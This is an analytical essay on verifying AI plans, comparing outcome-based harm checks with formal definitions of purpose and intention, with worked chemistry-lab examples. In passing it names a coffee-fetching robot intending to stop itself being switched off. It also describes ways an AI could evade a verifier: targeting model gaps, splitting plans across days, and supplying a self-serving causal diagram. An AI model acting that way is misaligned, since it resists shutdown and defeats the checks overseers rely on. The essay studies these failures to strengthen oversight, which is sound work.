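A laboratory can make a poisoning possible even though someone else carries it out. Control theorists account for this by treating other people as part of the disturbance, meaning the outside influences that a plan must remain safe against. But this also blocks orders from legitimate manufacturers. The laboratory can block fewer of them by limiting what the customer can do. For example, it could send the third batch only after an inspector has weighed the medicine that the customer made from the first two.

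The manufacturer passes this test with some delay. A poisoner who hoards the first 80 grams never receives the rest, and one who turns them into medicine ends up with 40 grams, which is below the threshold. Nobody has to ask what the customer wants. But the test needs an inspector, it works only when customers use the compound quickly and where someone can watch, and it doesn't stop a poisoner who has another supplier.

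A second supplier can lead ARIA's formula to pass a dangerous plan, because the formula compares acting with doing nothing. Suppose the same customer orders 120 grams from each of two laboratories, run by different AI systems, and there is a 1 in 100 chance that the customer is a poisoner who will succeed with either delivery alone. The first laboratory's verifier compares what happens if its AI system delivers with what happens if it does nothing. The second laboratory delivers in both cases, so the same people get hurt either way. The formula counts only people who would otherwise have been unharmed, so it returns zero and the plan passes. The second laboratory's plan passes for the same reason.

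If both laboratories had stayed idle, nobody would have been poisoned. Together they create a risk of 0.01, a hundred times ARIA's limit of 0.0001, and each of them has a valid proof that its own plan is safe. (The example is an inference from the formula, not one of Dalrymple's.)

The formula can clear both laboratories even if neither delivery is certain. If each laboratory delivers 99.5 per cent of the time, independently of the other, the formula counts against the first only the cases in which it delivers, the second fails to and the customer is a poisoner. The probability of that is about 0.00005, half the limit. But if each laboratory sends only 60 grams, so that the poisoner needs both deliveries, keeping either laboratory idle would prevent the harm, and the formula counts the full 0.01 against each. It therefore rules out two deliveries that together supply just enough poison but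 allows two that supply twice as much. The guardrail that Bengio and colleagues propose also compares acting with abstaining, so it would allow the larger deliveries too.

One possible fix is to compare the plan with what would happen if both AI systems did nothing. The verifier would then need to know about every other laboratory that might serve the same customer, including competitors that don't want to share their order records. It would also be judging the two systems together, so it still couldn't tell which one should stop.

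Another option is to drop the comparison and set a fixed limit on harm. Both laboratories would fail, but so would the plan to seal the leaking solvent drum, because the technician's remaining risk of 12 in 100,000 would still be above the limit.

A better theory of causation might do more. Dalrymple and colleagues cite Halpern and Pearl's formal definitions of causation and work by Beckers and colleagues on defining harm. Under some theories of this kind, the test is whether the first laboratory's delivery would have made a difference if the second had not delivered, and here it would have. Someone then has to decide which hypothetical changes to allow. If every change is allowed, almost anything that could have contributed to a poisoning counts as a cause of it.

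### Harm too small for the model

A model can also miss harm because it describes the world too coarsely. Suppose the laboratory's model tracks the compound to the nearest gram, and 0.2 grams of vapour escapes from each of three containers. The model still shows 40 grams in each container, because each leak is too small to change the rounded figure. But 0.6 grams has escaped in total, which would injure the technician if half a gram in the air is enough to do so.

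A sound abstraction fixes this problem. It is a simplified model in which every move the real system can make has a matching move, so it includes everything that can happen, though it may also include things that can't. For the laboratory, "40 grams" would have to mean that up to half a gram may have escaped. Three containers could then have lost up to 1.5 grams in total, so the verifier rejects the plan. It also rejects the plan when the seals are perfect, because a model at this level of detail doesn't distinguish perfect seals from leaking ones.

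Tracking the compound to the nearest hundredth of a gram would separate the two. The leaks would then total between 0.585 and 0.615 grams, while three good containers could have lost at most 0.015. But each container would have a hundred times as many possible values, so the verifier would have to consider a million times as many combinations for three containers. Dalrymple and colleagues note that a more abstract model can make verification easier by giving up accuracy. They rank models that soundly abstract the laws of physics near the top of their safety scale, and name the immense computation required as one of the main challenges.

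A sound abstraction is only as good as the detailed description it is based on. If nobody has thought of vapour, every coarser model will leave it out too. Asking about purpose would not help, since the manufacturer, the poisoner and the AI system may all be unaware of the leak.

### When purpose adds information

Judging a plan's purpose is more useful for harm that comes after the plan ends or from other people, and basic probability theory shows when it helps. This argument is an inference from the definitions already given, not a published theorem.

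Let x be one complete course of events after the verifier approves a plan, including everything that the customer, the AI system and everyone else go on to do. Let h(x) be 1 if the specification counts that course of events as harmful and 0 if it doesn't. Write π for the plan and G for somebody's purpose. The probability of harm, given both, is

P(harm | π, G) = Σₓ h(x) P(x | π, G)

An outcome specification covers only events, so the purpose G can't change h(x), only the probability of each course of events x. If the plan is complete and the model is correct, the plan already determines those probabilities. Then P(x | π, G) = P(x | π), and learning the purpose changes nothing. The on-site plan is close to this case, because medicine arrives no matter who places the order.

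If the plan is open-ended, each course of events has two parts: y, which the plan covers, and z, which comes afterwards. The formula becomes

P(harm | π, G) = Σ_y P(y | π) Σ_z h(y, z) P(z | y, G)

Purpose now matters to the extent that it helps predict z. Suppose one order in a thousand comes from a poisoner, and a poisoner who receives the compound succeeds nine times in ten. Suppose also that an order from an honest manufacturer leads to a poisoning, through theft or accident, 5 times in 100,000. Without information about the customer, the verifier gets a probability of about 0.00095, more than nine times ARIA's limit, and must refuse every order. For a customer known to be honest, the probability would be 0.00005 and the order would pass. For a known poisoner, it would be 0.9. Information about purpose would therefore let the verifier accept 999 of every thousand orders it otherwise has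 to refuse.

In this calculation, purpose is only one piece of evidence about what happens next, and other evidence can take its place. Once the inspector has weighed the medicine from the first two batches, the customer's reasons for ordering the third matter much less.

A verifier that approves one list of steps at a time can use the AI system's aims to help predict the next list. The aims add nothing to the prediction if the verifier approves a policy, because a policy already fixes the system's response to everything it might observe. An AI system could submit three plans on three days, each for a single batch, and a verifier that ignored the earlier plans would accept them all. The engineers can fix this by carrying the running total over from one day to the next, but only for quantities they have thought of counting.

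The argument assumes that the model is correct, but real models have gaps. An honest manufacturer's plan will run into a gap only by accident, while a poisoner, or an AI system with a harmful aim, may choose a plan because it runs into one. Model error is therefore more likely for some purposes than for others, and a single ε estimated from ordinary orders will be too low for the plans that matter most. This seems to be the best reason to consider purpose even when the plan looks complete.

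### Two pilots and a commander

Moral philosophers have a similar dispute about people. The traditional view, which underlies the doctrine of double effect, is that a bad intention can make an otherwise acceptable act wrong. Scanlon (2008) argues in *Moral Dimensions* that this view mostly confuses whether a person may do something with whether the person decided well. If someone breaks a promise for selfish reasons, the selfishness is a fault in how they decided, but the act is wrong because they had promised.

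Scanlon does allow intention a role in prediction. *Scanlon on Intention and Permissibility* (Lillehammer, 2010), a critical notice of the book, describes someone who breaks a promise in order to hurt the other person. The intention has what Scanlon calls "predictive significance" because it affects the likely consequences of the act and gives reason to worry about further harm. G has the same predictive role in the formula above.

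McMahan (2009), in *Intention, Permissibility, Terrorism, and War*, quotes an example Judith Jarvis Thomson uses to argue against judging acts by their intention. A pilot asks whether he may bomb a military target next to a children's hospital. He might want to destroy the target, knowing that the children will die. Or he might want to kill the children to terrorise the enemy, and bomb the target only because the explosion will reach them. The bombs, the deaths and the effect on the war are the same in both cases. Thomson finds it absurd to tell the pilot that the answer depends on his intention, as though he should decide by "looking inward".

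In another of Thomson's examples, Alfred wants his wife dead and buys what he believes is poison, but it is the only cure for the illness that is killing her. Thomson thinks it is obviously permissible for him to give it to her. A verifier that judged only effects would allow this, while one that refused plans with murderous purposes would block it, and she would die. Alfred's purpose is a poor guide to what this dose will do, but it helps predict what he may try afterwards. If his wife recovers, he will still want her dead, so a sensible verifier would check his next order closely.

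Scanlon had earlier defended a similar position in *Intention and Permissibility*, his symposium with Jonathan Dancy. He imagines a commander describing a planned raid to the prime minister. It would be strange for the prime minister to answer that whether the raid is permissible depends on what the commander intends. Scanlon thinks terror bombing is wrong because killing civilians is not a military objective and so can't justify the raid, whatever the pilot intends. He adds that he hasn't shown that intention never makes an act wrong.

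McMahan defends the traditional view, which he says had probably become a minority position among moral philosophers. He replies that people don't have to inspect their own intentions to work out what is permissible, since they usually form an intention only after settling that question. The terror bomber has already formed his intention, and others can tell him that he must not act on it. McMahan says that Alfred may give his wife the medicine with an acceptable intention, but not with the intention of killing her. Because Alfred can hardly have an acceptable intention while he believes the medicine is poison, McMahan also distinguishes what is permissible given the facts from what is permissible given a person's beliefs.

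On this reply, purpose matters in judging Alfred, but much less in deciding whether to stop him. McMahan thinks we should encourage Alfred to hand over the medicine, even though Alfred would be acting wrongly. He also imagines a commander who must choose between a well-meaning pilot who would probably be shot down and a skilled one who wants to kill the children. If the raid is justified by its effects, McMahan says, the commander may send the skilled pilot. The philosopher Walen similarly argues against Thomson that even if others may encourage an act whatever the intention behind it, it doesn't follow that the agent may perform it whatever the intention.

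McMahan is writing about soldiers, but a verifier is in much the same position as his commander, deciding whether to let something go ahead when the intention is someone else's. He even says that we should save 101 people from falling off a cliff by accident rather than 100 others from being pushed, provided the murderer will be locked up afterwards and unable to harm anyone else. That condition lets him set aside what we could predict from the murderer's purpose. A laboratory that has just supplied a poisoner usually can't set this aside, because the poisoner may go on to harm others.

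None of this settles the moral question. Even Markoč, whose doctoral dissertation sides with Thomson and Scanlon on intention, finds the best-known arguments for their view flawed. But a verifier often doesn't need an answer, because Thomson's critics and allies can agree that it should consider a plan's effects, and that the plan's purpose helps predict them.

The exception is harm that partly consists of an intention. Lillehammer imagines someone who truthfully tells a person's friends that the person failed in a talent competition, purely to humiliate that person. He argues that the intention makes this an act of humiliation, and that it may be wrong even if the victim has grown used to such treatment and no longer minds. If a specification must rule out humiliation in this sense, h depends on G and the earlier argument fails. The laboratory's specification avoids this problem because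 a person can be poisoned by accident.

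## Formal definitions of what a plan is for

A customer's purpose can help a verifier predict what happens after a plan ends, but only if somebody defines purpose precisely enough for a computer to check it. Privacy law gave computer scientists a reason to attempt such a definition. US health privacy rules let hospital staff use a patient's records for treatment but not for gossip, so software that enforces the rules needs a definition of "for treatment".

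In *Formalizing and Enforcing Purpose Restrictions in Privacy Policies*, Tschantz, Datta and Wing (2012) proposed that an action is for a purpose if it is part of a plan for achieving that purpose as well as possible. After this work on checking purposes, Wing co-wrote *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, which makes the case for checking effects.

### A physician and an X-ray

The definition uses a Markov decision process (MDP), a standard model of decisions whose results depend partly on chance. An MDP lists the possible states of the world, the actions available, and the probability that each action leads from one state to another. It also has a reward, a number for taking a given action in a given state, and a discount factor γ between 0 and 1, which makes later rewards worth less. The best strategy is the one with the highest expected value of

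r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …

where r₀ is the reward from the first action, r₁ the reward from the next, and so on.

Tschantz and colleagues use the reward to measure how well an action serves one purpose. Treatment and profit, for example, have different rewards but the same states and actions. An action can be for treatment only if someone who cared about nothing but treatment might have chosen it.

In their example, a hospital physician also owns a private practice with a new way of testing X-rays for bone damage. He takes a patient's X-ray and sends the record to his own practice. He says he needed a diagnosis, but the hospital's auditor suspects he wanted the fee.

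In the auditor's model, the X-ray shows the physician what is wrong 9 times in 10. Otherwise he needs the practice's test, which works 8 times in 10. A diagnosis has a reward of 12 and everything else 0. The example doesn't specify γ, so suppose it is 0.9.

If the X-ray is clear, diagnosing the patient at once is worth 12. Sending the record first delays the diagnosis by one step, so it is worth 0.9 × 12 = 10.8. No optimal plan for treatment includes sending the record, so a physician who sends it isn't doing so for treatment. If the X-ray is unclear, sending the record is worth 0.9 × 0.8 × 12 = 8.64, while doing nothing is worth 0. Sending it is then for treatment, even for patients who don't get a diagnosis as a result.

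Discounting doesn't rule out every pointless action. Once the physician has made his diagnosis, no rewards are left to delay, so sending the record afterwards doesn't lower the plan's value, and an ordinary MDP would allow it. Tschantz and colleagues therefore add a "stop" action worth zero and require the planner to stop when no other action is worth more. They call a step that breaks this rule redundant.

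A verifier could use the same rule in the chemistry laboratory. Suppose the AI system declares that its plan is to supply the manufacturer, but the plan sends one of the three batches to another address. That delivery does not serve the declared purpose, so the verifier could refuse the plan without identifying the hidden goal behind it. The rule would not stop a poisoner who orders exactly what a manufacturer would order.

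### What an audit can prove

To audit the physician, a program first calculates the best achievable value in every state. It then flags any action in his log that was worth less than the best one available or was redundant.

Suppose the hospital's rule is that staff may use records only for treatment. If the program flags a physician's action, he broke the rule, assuming the model is right. He may also have broken it without being flagged, because the best actions for treatment may also be the best actions for another purpose. For example, a physician who sends an unclear X-ray to his own practice may want the diagnosis or the fee, and the log looks the same either way. Tschantz and colleagues call proving compliance with this sort of rule "practically impossible".

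Now suppose the rule forbids staff to use records for profit. If the physician's actions don't fit any optimal plan for profit, the auditor can conclude that he obeyed. If they do fit one, the auditor can't tell whether he obeyed. Under both rules, the auditor can be sure only that the actions were not for a given purpose. The authors suggest that an auditor enforcing the rule against profit save time by investigating only logs that fit an optimal plan for profit but not one for treatment.

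They give the physician a fee of 9 each time he sends a record, and say that his whole strategy could then be for either treatment or profit. I don't think this follows from their numbers. A physician who wanted only money would also send the clear X-rays and collect 9 for each, whereas the best strategy for treatment never sends them. He would act the same way for either purpose with one patient whose X-ray is unclear, but not over a month of patients. A verifier could therefore learn more about purpose from a policy, which covers every case, than from a single plan, though it remains an open question whether behaviour can ever identify a purpose completely.

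The example also assumes that people have one purpose at a time. Under that assumption, a physician who wanted only the fee would stop once he had earned it, because making a diagnosis pays him nothing. A real cheat would make the diagnosis anyway to keep his job. In an earlier report, *On the Semantics of Purpose Requirements in Privacy Policies*, Tschantz, Datta and Wing (2011) accept that most people pursue several purposes at once, and that it can then be hard to tell which one an action is for.

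Even a proof that the physician broke the rule assumes that he is a good planner. A tired physician who sends a clear X-ray by mistake looks the same as a greedy one. By the 2012 paper's own account, its model holds people to "unrealistically high standards". That assumption may suit a capable AI planner better, but only if the AI system and the auditor agree about what each action is likely to do.

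The audit was designed for use after the event, but it was also run on imaginary logs to help write rules in advance, which is closer to a verifier's job. One example concerned when a physician may read the records of someone who isn't currently a patient, in case that person turns up later. The physician could instead spend the time studying medical literature, which would help with every patient. If the chance of seeing that person was 1 in 10,000, reading the record counted as being for treatment only if it improved the person's care about 9,700 times as much as studying would. A hospital could turn this into a simple rule against reading the records of people its physicians are unlikely to see.

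The calculations were slow even for this small problem. When the imaginary physician could remember two past actions, the model had 1,088 states and a check took at most 27 seconds on a small laptop. With three past actions, the model had 16,250 states and a check took up to 70 minutes. A model of a whole laboratory and its customers would be far larger.

### What people mean by "for"

Tschantz and colleagues tested their definition with an online questionnaire. Respondents read that a hospital may share a patient's record with an outside specialist only to provide treatment. They then read four versions of a story in which a case worker shared a record. The case worker's sole goal was either to treat the patient or to cut the hospital's costs, and the specialist either succeeded or failed in treating the patient.

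Of the 207 people who completed the questionnaire, the researchers excluded 20 who got two or more simple factual questions about the stories wrong. The other 187 answered as follows when asked whether the case worker had obeyed the policy.

| Case worker's goal | Specialist's treatment | Obeyed | Did not obey |
|---|---|---|---|
| Treat the patient | Succeeded | 97% | 2% |
| Treat the patient | Failed | 95% | 4% |
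| Cut costs | Succeeded | 24% | 71% |
| Cut costs | Failed | 17% | 79% |

The goal of the plan mattered much more to most people than whether the treatment worked. This is good evidence against defining purpose by results, as some earlier privacy software did, and it supports the idea that purpose depends on planning. But the stories explicitly mentioned the case worker's plan, which the authors acknowledge may have prompted people to think about planning. The stories also never described a case worker who sincerely tried to help the patient but chose a poor plan, so the survey didn't test whether the plan has to be the best one.

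### Using information for a purpose

Some privacy rules restrict what people may think about rather than what they may do. *Purpose Restrictions on Information Use* (Tschantz, Datta and Wing, 2013) gives the example of an advertising network that has promised not to use visitors' gender for marketing. Its database may return gender along with other details, so an auditor can't tell from the search alone whether the network used it.

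The network has three advertisements. One scores 9 with women and 3 with men, another scores 3 with women and 9 with men, and a neutral one scores 7 with everyone. Half the visitors are women. If the database always records gender and γ is 0.9, looking it up and then showing the best advertisement is worth 0.9 × 9 = 8.1. If the network has no information about a visitor's gender, the neutral advertisement scores 7 and each of the others averages 6, so the network should show the neutral one.

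The auditor calculates how the network would behave if it couldn't tell men from women, by treating any two observations that differ only in the forbidden information as the same. Because the model also has to track the network's beliefs, it is a partially observable MDP, in which the planner has incomplete information about the state of the world. The auditor flags the network if it shows a visitor anything except the neutral advertisement.

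The paper gives two definitions of obeying the rule. Under the cognitive definition, a network obeys the rule only if it planned without using gender. Under the behaviourist definition, it only has to act as it would have if it had planned that way. A network that shows the neutral advertisement because somebody is paying it a kickback satisfies the behaviourist definition but not the cognitive one.

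An auditor who can solve the model exactly can prove compliance in the behaviourist sense. No algorithm can solve every model of this type exactly, so in practice the auditor may have to approximate. A violation is still open to interpretation. The authors say the network may have used the forbidden information, pursued another purpose, believed in a different model or planned badly.

They also prove that a system that plans without the forbidden information behaves the same whatever that information is. This is a version of noninterference, an established idea in computer security, and one of the hyperproperties that Dalrymple and colleagues allow in a safety specification. So a verifier could enforce part of this purpose rule by comparing possible runs of the system, without determining its goals.

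### Intention as a reason for acting

Another way to define purpose is to ask which results would have made the action unnecessary. *Towards Formal Definitions of Blameworthiness, Intention, and Moral Responsibility* (Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner, 2018) does this with causal models, which are sets of equations that describe how changing one thing would change others. The definition also requires the agent's beliefs, expressed as probabilities, and its utilities, which are numbers representing how much it values each result.

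In their example, Louis plants a bomb where his cousin Rufus is having lunch with Sibella. Rufus stands between Louis and an inheritance. Rufus's death is worth 100 to Louis, and going to prison is worth −200. If the chance of prison is 10 per cent, planting the bomb is worth 100 − 20 = 80.

If Rufus were certain to die anyway, leaving the bomb at home would be worth 100, so Louis would leave it there. If Sibella alone were certain to die, leaving it at home would be worth nothing, and he would still plant it. Louis therefore intends to affect whether Rufus dies, but not whether Sibella dies.

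Now suppose each death is worth 50 to him. If either one were certain to happen anyway, leaving the bomb at home would be worth 50 and planting it would be worth 80, so he would still plant it. He would stay at home only if both deaths were certain. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner therefore look for a smallest set of results that would remove his reason to act if they were certain to happen anyway, and count him as intending to affect everything in it.

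What a person intends by an action can depend on which alternative the action is compared with. One paper gives the example of a man who takes a job that pays $1,000 and impresses his girlfriend, when another job would have paid the same and pleased his parents. Compared with having no job, he intends both to earn the money and to impress his girlfriend. Compared with the other job, he intends only to impress her. ARIA's harm formula also depends on a choice of alternative, because it compares the AI system's plan with doing nothing.

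Intending to affect something is also different from intending what actually happens. A surgeon who operates on a patient with lung cancer intends to affect whether the patient lives, but if the patient dies, the surgeon didn't intend the death. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner therefore also define intending to bring about a result, which requires that the result be the best one possible for the agent.

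Ward, MacDermott and colleagues (2024) show in *The Reasons that Agents Act* that this requirement goes wrong. In their example, a video recommendation algorithm aims to keep people watching. It can show a user either videos that suit their tastes or addictive ones. Sometimes the user falls asleep with the app running, which gives the algorithm an even higher score, but the algorithm can't cause this.

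The 2018 definition gets two cases backwards. Under it, the algorithm intends the user to "watch" when the user is asleep, because that is the best possible result, but not when it shows the user an addictive video and they stay awake for it.

Ward and colleagues fix the problem by asking about particular results in particular circumstances. In simplified form, an agent following policy π intends a set of results Y if there is an alternative policy π′ such that

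E[U under π] ≤ E[U under π′, with Y fixed as π would have made it]

where E[U] is the agent's expected utility. The set must be as small as possible, and so must the set of circumstances in which Y is fixed. Fixing what happens while the user is asleep makes no difference to the choice of policy, so those circumstances drop out. The authors prove that an agent can't intentionally cause something on this definition unless its decision was a cause of it in the agent's own model of the world.

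They also prove that an agent can intend a result only if a causal path runs from its decision to the result and on to something it values. Suppose Bob burns down his garage to claim the insurance, and the fire destroys Alice's car. No path runs from the car's destruction to anything Bob values, so he didn't intend it, even if he knew it would happen. But a robot sent to fetch coffee may intend to stop people switching it off, because staying on helps it fetch the coffee. A verifier could therefore use a causal diagram to rule out some intentions without estimating any probabilities.

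### Testing an agent's intentions

People usually can't read an AI system's beliefs and utilities, so Ward and colleagues also propose a behavioural test. An observer guarantees a result and watches whether the agent changes what it does. A change is evidence that the agent was acting to achieve that result. The test matches the definition based on beliefs if the agent always responds optimally to changes and changes its policy only when it gains by doing so.

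Ward and colleagues first apply the test to experiments that other researchers had run with CoinRun, a video game in which the player has to collect a coin. One agent had trained on levels where the coin was always at the far right. When the researchers put the coin in front of it, the agent kept running to the right. Guaranteeing the coin didn't change its behaviour, so Ward and colleagues conclude that it had not intended to get the coin. Another agent, trained with coins in many places, did change its route, so they conclude that it had intended to get the coin. Both agents would have run right on the original levels, so the difference showed only on the changed ones.

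Ward and colleagues then prompted GPT-4, a language model OpenAI released in 2023. When a user reported a possible heart attack and asked about chewing aspirin, GPT-4 told the user to call for help and not to self-treat. When the user added that an ambulance was already coming, GPT-4 recommended the aspirin. The change suggests that GPT-4 had intended its first answer to make the user seek help.

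In another test, GPT-4 was told to get the user to say "banana". It stopped hinting once the user said the word, but kept hinting if the user said "apple".

The most awkward result came from a request to translate French instructions for making an explosive. GPT-4 translated them, but refused when the user added that they already knew how to make the explosive and named it. Applied naively, the test implies that GPT-4 had intended to teach the user how to make explosives. The paper offers two other explanations. GPT-4 may not have recognised what the instructions were for until the user named the explosive, or naming it may have made GPT-4 give more weight to avoiding harm and less to being helpful.

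In language models, it is hard to change one fact without changing how the model interprets the request. These demonstrations also used single prompts and reported no success rates, so they are weak evidence about GPT-4. But the test could be useful in the laboratory. If engineers tell the AI system that the manufacturer already has all the compound it needs, and the system still plans to make and ship three batches, supplying the manufacturer was probably not its reason for making them.

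*Ethical Implications of Training Deceptive AI* has since included the definition in its account of what it means for an AI system to deceive.

### A car that hits a pedestrian

In *Analyzing Intentional Behavior in Autonomous Agents under Uncertainty*, Cano Córdoba, Judson and colleagues (2023) look for signs of intention without examining the agent's reasons. They measure how close its behaviour comes to the best possible way of bringing about an outcome. To do this, they use probabilistic model checking, which calculates the exact probability that a modelled system will reach a given state.

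Suppose P_max is the highest probability of a collision that any reasonable driving policy could produce, P_min is the lowest, and P is the probability under the car's actual policy. The intention quotient is

ρ = (P − P_min) / (P_max − P_min)

A car scores 1 if it does everything it can to hit a pedestrian and 0 if it does everything it can to avoid one. The scope of agency, P_max − P_min, measures how much the car's choices matter. If the road is so icy that a collision is almost certain whatever the car does, its behaviour is weak evidence of its intentions.

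In their test case, a simulated car hits a pedestrian at a crosswalk. The road is slippery and a parked truck blocks the view. The model has about 120,000 states. If the scope of agency was at least 0.5, the researchers counted a quotient of at least 0.75 as evidence of intention and a quotient of at most 0.25 as evidence against it.

For the original accident, the quotient was 0.73 but the scope of agency was only 0.18, so there was not enough evidence. The program then generated similar accidents in which the road was more or less slippery, the pedestrian was more or less careful, or the truck was missing. Across the 21 versions, including the original, the average quotient rose to 0.84 and the scope of agency reached 0.50. The researchers concluded that the car showed evidence of intending to hit the pedestrian. The analysis took a little over five minutes.

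They also compared this car with two others in the same situation. The first car scored 0.86, again after 21 versions. The second scored 0.14 after 26, which is evidence that it didn't intend a collision. The third settled at about 0.53, and the result was still inconclusive after 100 versions.

A high score shows that behaviour fits an intention, but not that the intention produced it. A car whose goal is to arrive quickly, and which ignores pedestrians, might drive almost exactly like one whose goal is to hit them. Ward's test could distinguish them, because making a collision certain would change how the second car drives but give the first no reason to drive differently.

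The same problem arises in the laboratory example. If delivering the compound to a poisoner gives a 0.9 probability of poisoning and refusing gives 0, an AI system that delivers it has a quotient of 1 and a scope of agency of 0.9, even if it believed the customer was a manufacturer. Cano Córdoba and colleagues acknowledge that the method does not account for the agent's beliefs.

If the model instead contains an ordinary customer with a 1 in 1,000 chance of being a poisoner, the quotient is still 1, but the scope of agency falls to about 0.001, so the method gives no verdict. This is the right result for an honest AI system, but the method would also miss a system that made thousands of deliveries so that one might reach a poisoner.

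*Towards Responsible AI* has since restated the quotient for conditions written as logical formulas. This version suits a verifier that already has a safety specification, because engineers can use the same formal vocabulary to describe what they suspect the system is trying to do.

### Harm as a means and harm as a side effect

The doctrine of double effect allows some acts that cause harm as a side effect of doing good, but not acts that use harm as a means to the good result.

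The standard illustration is a runaway trolley that will kill five people unless somebody pulls a lever to send it down a side track, where it will kill one person. Most people think pulling the lever is reasonable. In another version, the side track loops back towards the five, and the trolley stops only because it hits the person on the loop. People typically judge pulling the lever less acceptable here, although one person dies and five survive in both versions.

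Govindarajulu and Bringsjord (2017), in *On Automating the Doctrine of Double Effect*, express the doctrine in a formal logic that can represent what an agent knows, believes and intends. An action passes if it isn't forbidden in itself, if its benefits exceed its harms by a set amount, if the agent intends at least one good effect and no bad ones, and if no bad effect is a means to a good one. They add that the agent should wish it didn't have to act, but leave this condition out of their program because it is hard to formalise.

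They suggest using the program to check other AI systems, much as a software verifier checks code. These systems could be neural networks or conventional planners, as long as they expose the information the program needs. This is probably the closest of these proposals to a verifier that judges both effects and purpose.

To decide whether a harm is a means, the program deletes every statement about the objects involved in the harm. If the program can no longer show that the good result happens, it counts the harm as a means. Deleting the one person makes no difference to the five when that person is on an ordinary side track, but on the loop it leaves nothing to stop the trolley, so the five die.

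The authors say this definition is "far from perfect", and that it becomes less intuitive when the same object is involved in both effects. The laboratory example shows how this can lead to a serious failure, in which the verdict on the same accident depends on how the engineers describe it. If the technician breathes in some of the toxic compound while the AI system is making it, the engineers could describe the harm as "the compound injures the technician". The program then deletes the compound, which prevents the medicine from being made, so it treats the injury as a means of making medicine. If the engineers instead write "the technician is injured", the program deletes only the technician. The automated laboratory still makes the medicine, so the program treats the injury as a side effect.

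Philosophers have long raised a similar objection, often called the problem of closeness, to the doctrine itself. The terror bomber could say that he only needs the enemy to believe his victims are dead until the war ends, so their deaths are a side effect of making them look dead. Most people would find this excuse absurd, but it is hard to write a rule that rejects it without also counting ordinary side effects as means.

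Causal definitions of intention have this problem too. If a diagram shows the deaths causing the enemy's belief, the deaths can count as intended under Ward's definition. If it shows the explosion causing the deaths and the belief separately, the deaths are a side effect. The person who draws the diagram may therefore determine the verdict, and an AI system that supplies its own diagram would have a reason to choose the second version.

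A program can also apply part of the doctrine without mentioning intentions. *Macro Ethics Principles for Responsible AI Systems* (2022) describes a system by Berreby and colleagues that forbids an action if it is bad in itself, if its overall effects are bad, or if it causes a bad effect that leads to a good one. These rules require only a list of bad actions, values for the effects and an account of what causes what. A verifier that judges plan structure could use them without a theory of the AI system's mind, but it would still have to decide how to describe each effect.

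### What someone has to supply

Each definition leaves people to provide information that the mathematics can't supply.

| Definition | Model of the world | Purposes and values | Assumption about the agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planning for a purpose | An MDP of the agent's situation and choices | Rewards for each purpose to be tested | It plans optimally for one purpose at a time |
| Planning without certain information | An MDP with the agent's observations and initial beliefs | Rewards for the purpose, and a list of forbidden information | It plans optimally |
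| Causal intention, from beliefs | A causal model as the agent sees it | The agent's utilities, and alternatives for comparison | It maximises expected utility |
| Causal intention, from behaviour | A causal model that fits both the world and the agent's beliefs, and a way to fix results | The results to be tested | It responds optimally to changes |
| Intention quotient | A complete MDP and the agent's policy | The event to be tested, and thresholds | It need not be optimal, but poor planning lowers its score |
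| Automated double effect | A logical description of the situation | Values for effects, a list of forbidden actions, and the agent's intentions | Its recorded intentions are its real ones |

Engineers who build a guaranteed safe system already have to supply a world model, so a purpose check could reuse much of their work. They would also have to specify which purposes to look for, and a list of harmful purposes will probably miss some. An only-for rule avoids this problem because it needs rewards only for the purpose people want to allow. The verifier could refuse any plan that isn't among the best ways to achieve that purpose, whatever the plan is really for.

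But this would also block plans that are merely cautious or inefficient. If a chemist orders 130 grams of the compound because 10 grams might spill, and the engineers' model doesn't include spills, the extra 10 grams count as redundant and the verifier rejects the order.

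## What happens to a guarantee when purpose is inferred

Even with an exact definition of purpose, a verifier has to infer what a particular customer or AI system wants, usually from what they do. Computer scientists study this problem as inverse reinforcement learning. The task is to infer a reward from behaviour, whereas in ordinary reinforcement learning the reward is given and the task is to find the behaviour that earns the most of it.

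The main difficulty, identified in Ng and Russell's *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* (2000), is that many different rewards can make the same behaviour optimal. The most trivial is a reward of zero for everything. Every policy is optimal under it, as The Gradient's *Learning from humans* points out, so no behaviour can rule it out. If a customer turns the toxic intermediate into medicine every month, that behaviour is consistent with wanting medicine, but also with having no preferences at all.

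Ng and Russell suggested picking the reward that most sharply separates the observed behaviour from worse alternatives. This rules out the zero reward, under which no alternative is worse. But it is only a way to choose among the many rewards that fit the behaviour, and the chosen one may still be wrong.

Some of the remaining ambiguity is harmless, because doubling every reward doesn't change what anyone prefers. But *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* (2026) sets out a theorem about a more troublesome kind. It concerns agents that choose better actions more often but not always. Even unlimited data about such an agent's behaviour in one environment can't distinguish its reward r from any other reward of the form

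r′(s, a) = r(s, a) + Φ(s) − γE[Φ(s′)]

where s is the state, a is the action, s′ is the next state and γ is the discount factor. Φ, the potential, can be any bounded function of the state.

Suppose γ is 0.9, and Φ is 10 when the AI system holds the toxic compound and 0 otherwise. Making the compound then gives the system a reward of −9, and shipping it at the next step gives a reward of 10, which discounting reduces to 9. These cancel, so the system behaves exactly like one whose reward doesn't depend on holding the compound. But if a supplier leaves some compound at the loading bay, the system can get the 10 without first taking the −9. Unlike the other system, it now has a reason to look for the compound.

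### Goals and planning mistakes

People also plan badly, which adds a second unknown. In *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) model a person's policy as π = p(R), where R is the person's reward and p is the planner, which turns the reward into behaviour and includes the person's biases and mistakes. An observer sees only the policy π.

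For any policy and any reward, some planner produces that policy when given that reward, because a planner could produce the same policy whatever the reward is. So without assumptions about how people plan, their behaviour doesn't narrow down what they might want.

Armstrong and Mindermann find that preferring the simplest explanation doesn't rule out such contrived planners. They measure simplicity by Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest computer program that produces a given description. If p and R explain the behaviour, so do the opposite reward, −R, and a planner that reverses the sign of any reward it receives and then plans as p would. Reversing a sign takes very little code, so the two explanations are about equally simple.

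The customer who makes medicine every month could be a competent manufacturer who wants patients to recover, or a poisoner who wants them to suffer but always picks the worst possible way to achieve it. The second explanation fits the behaviour as well as the first and is about as simple, even though most people would call it absurd.

The simplest explanations of a person's behavior are no better. One is that the person has no goals and just behaves this way, and another is that their only goal is to do exactly what they do. A realistic account has to include many biases. In one experiment the paper cites, the last digits of people's social security numbers changed how much they would pay for goods, and the effect seemed to be stronger for chocolate than for wine. Armstrong and Mindermann argue that any realistic account is therefore more complex than the simplest ones, but they present this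 as a conjecture. The result about opposite rewards is firmer, since it requires only a programming language in which reversing a sign takes little code.

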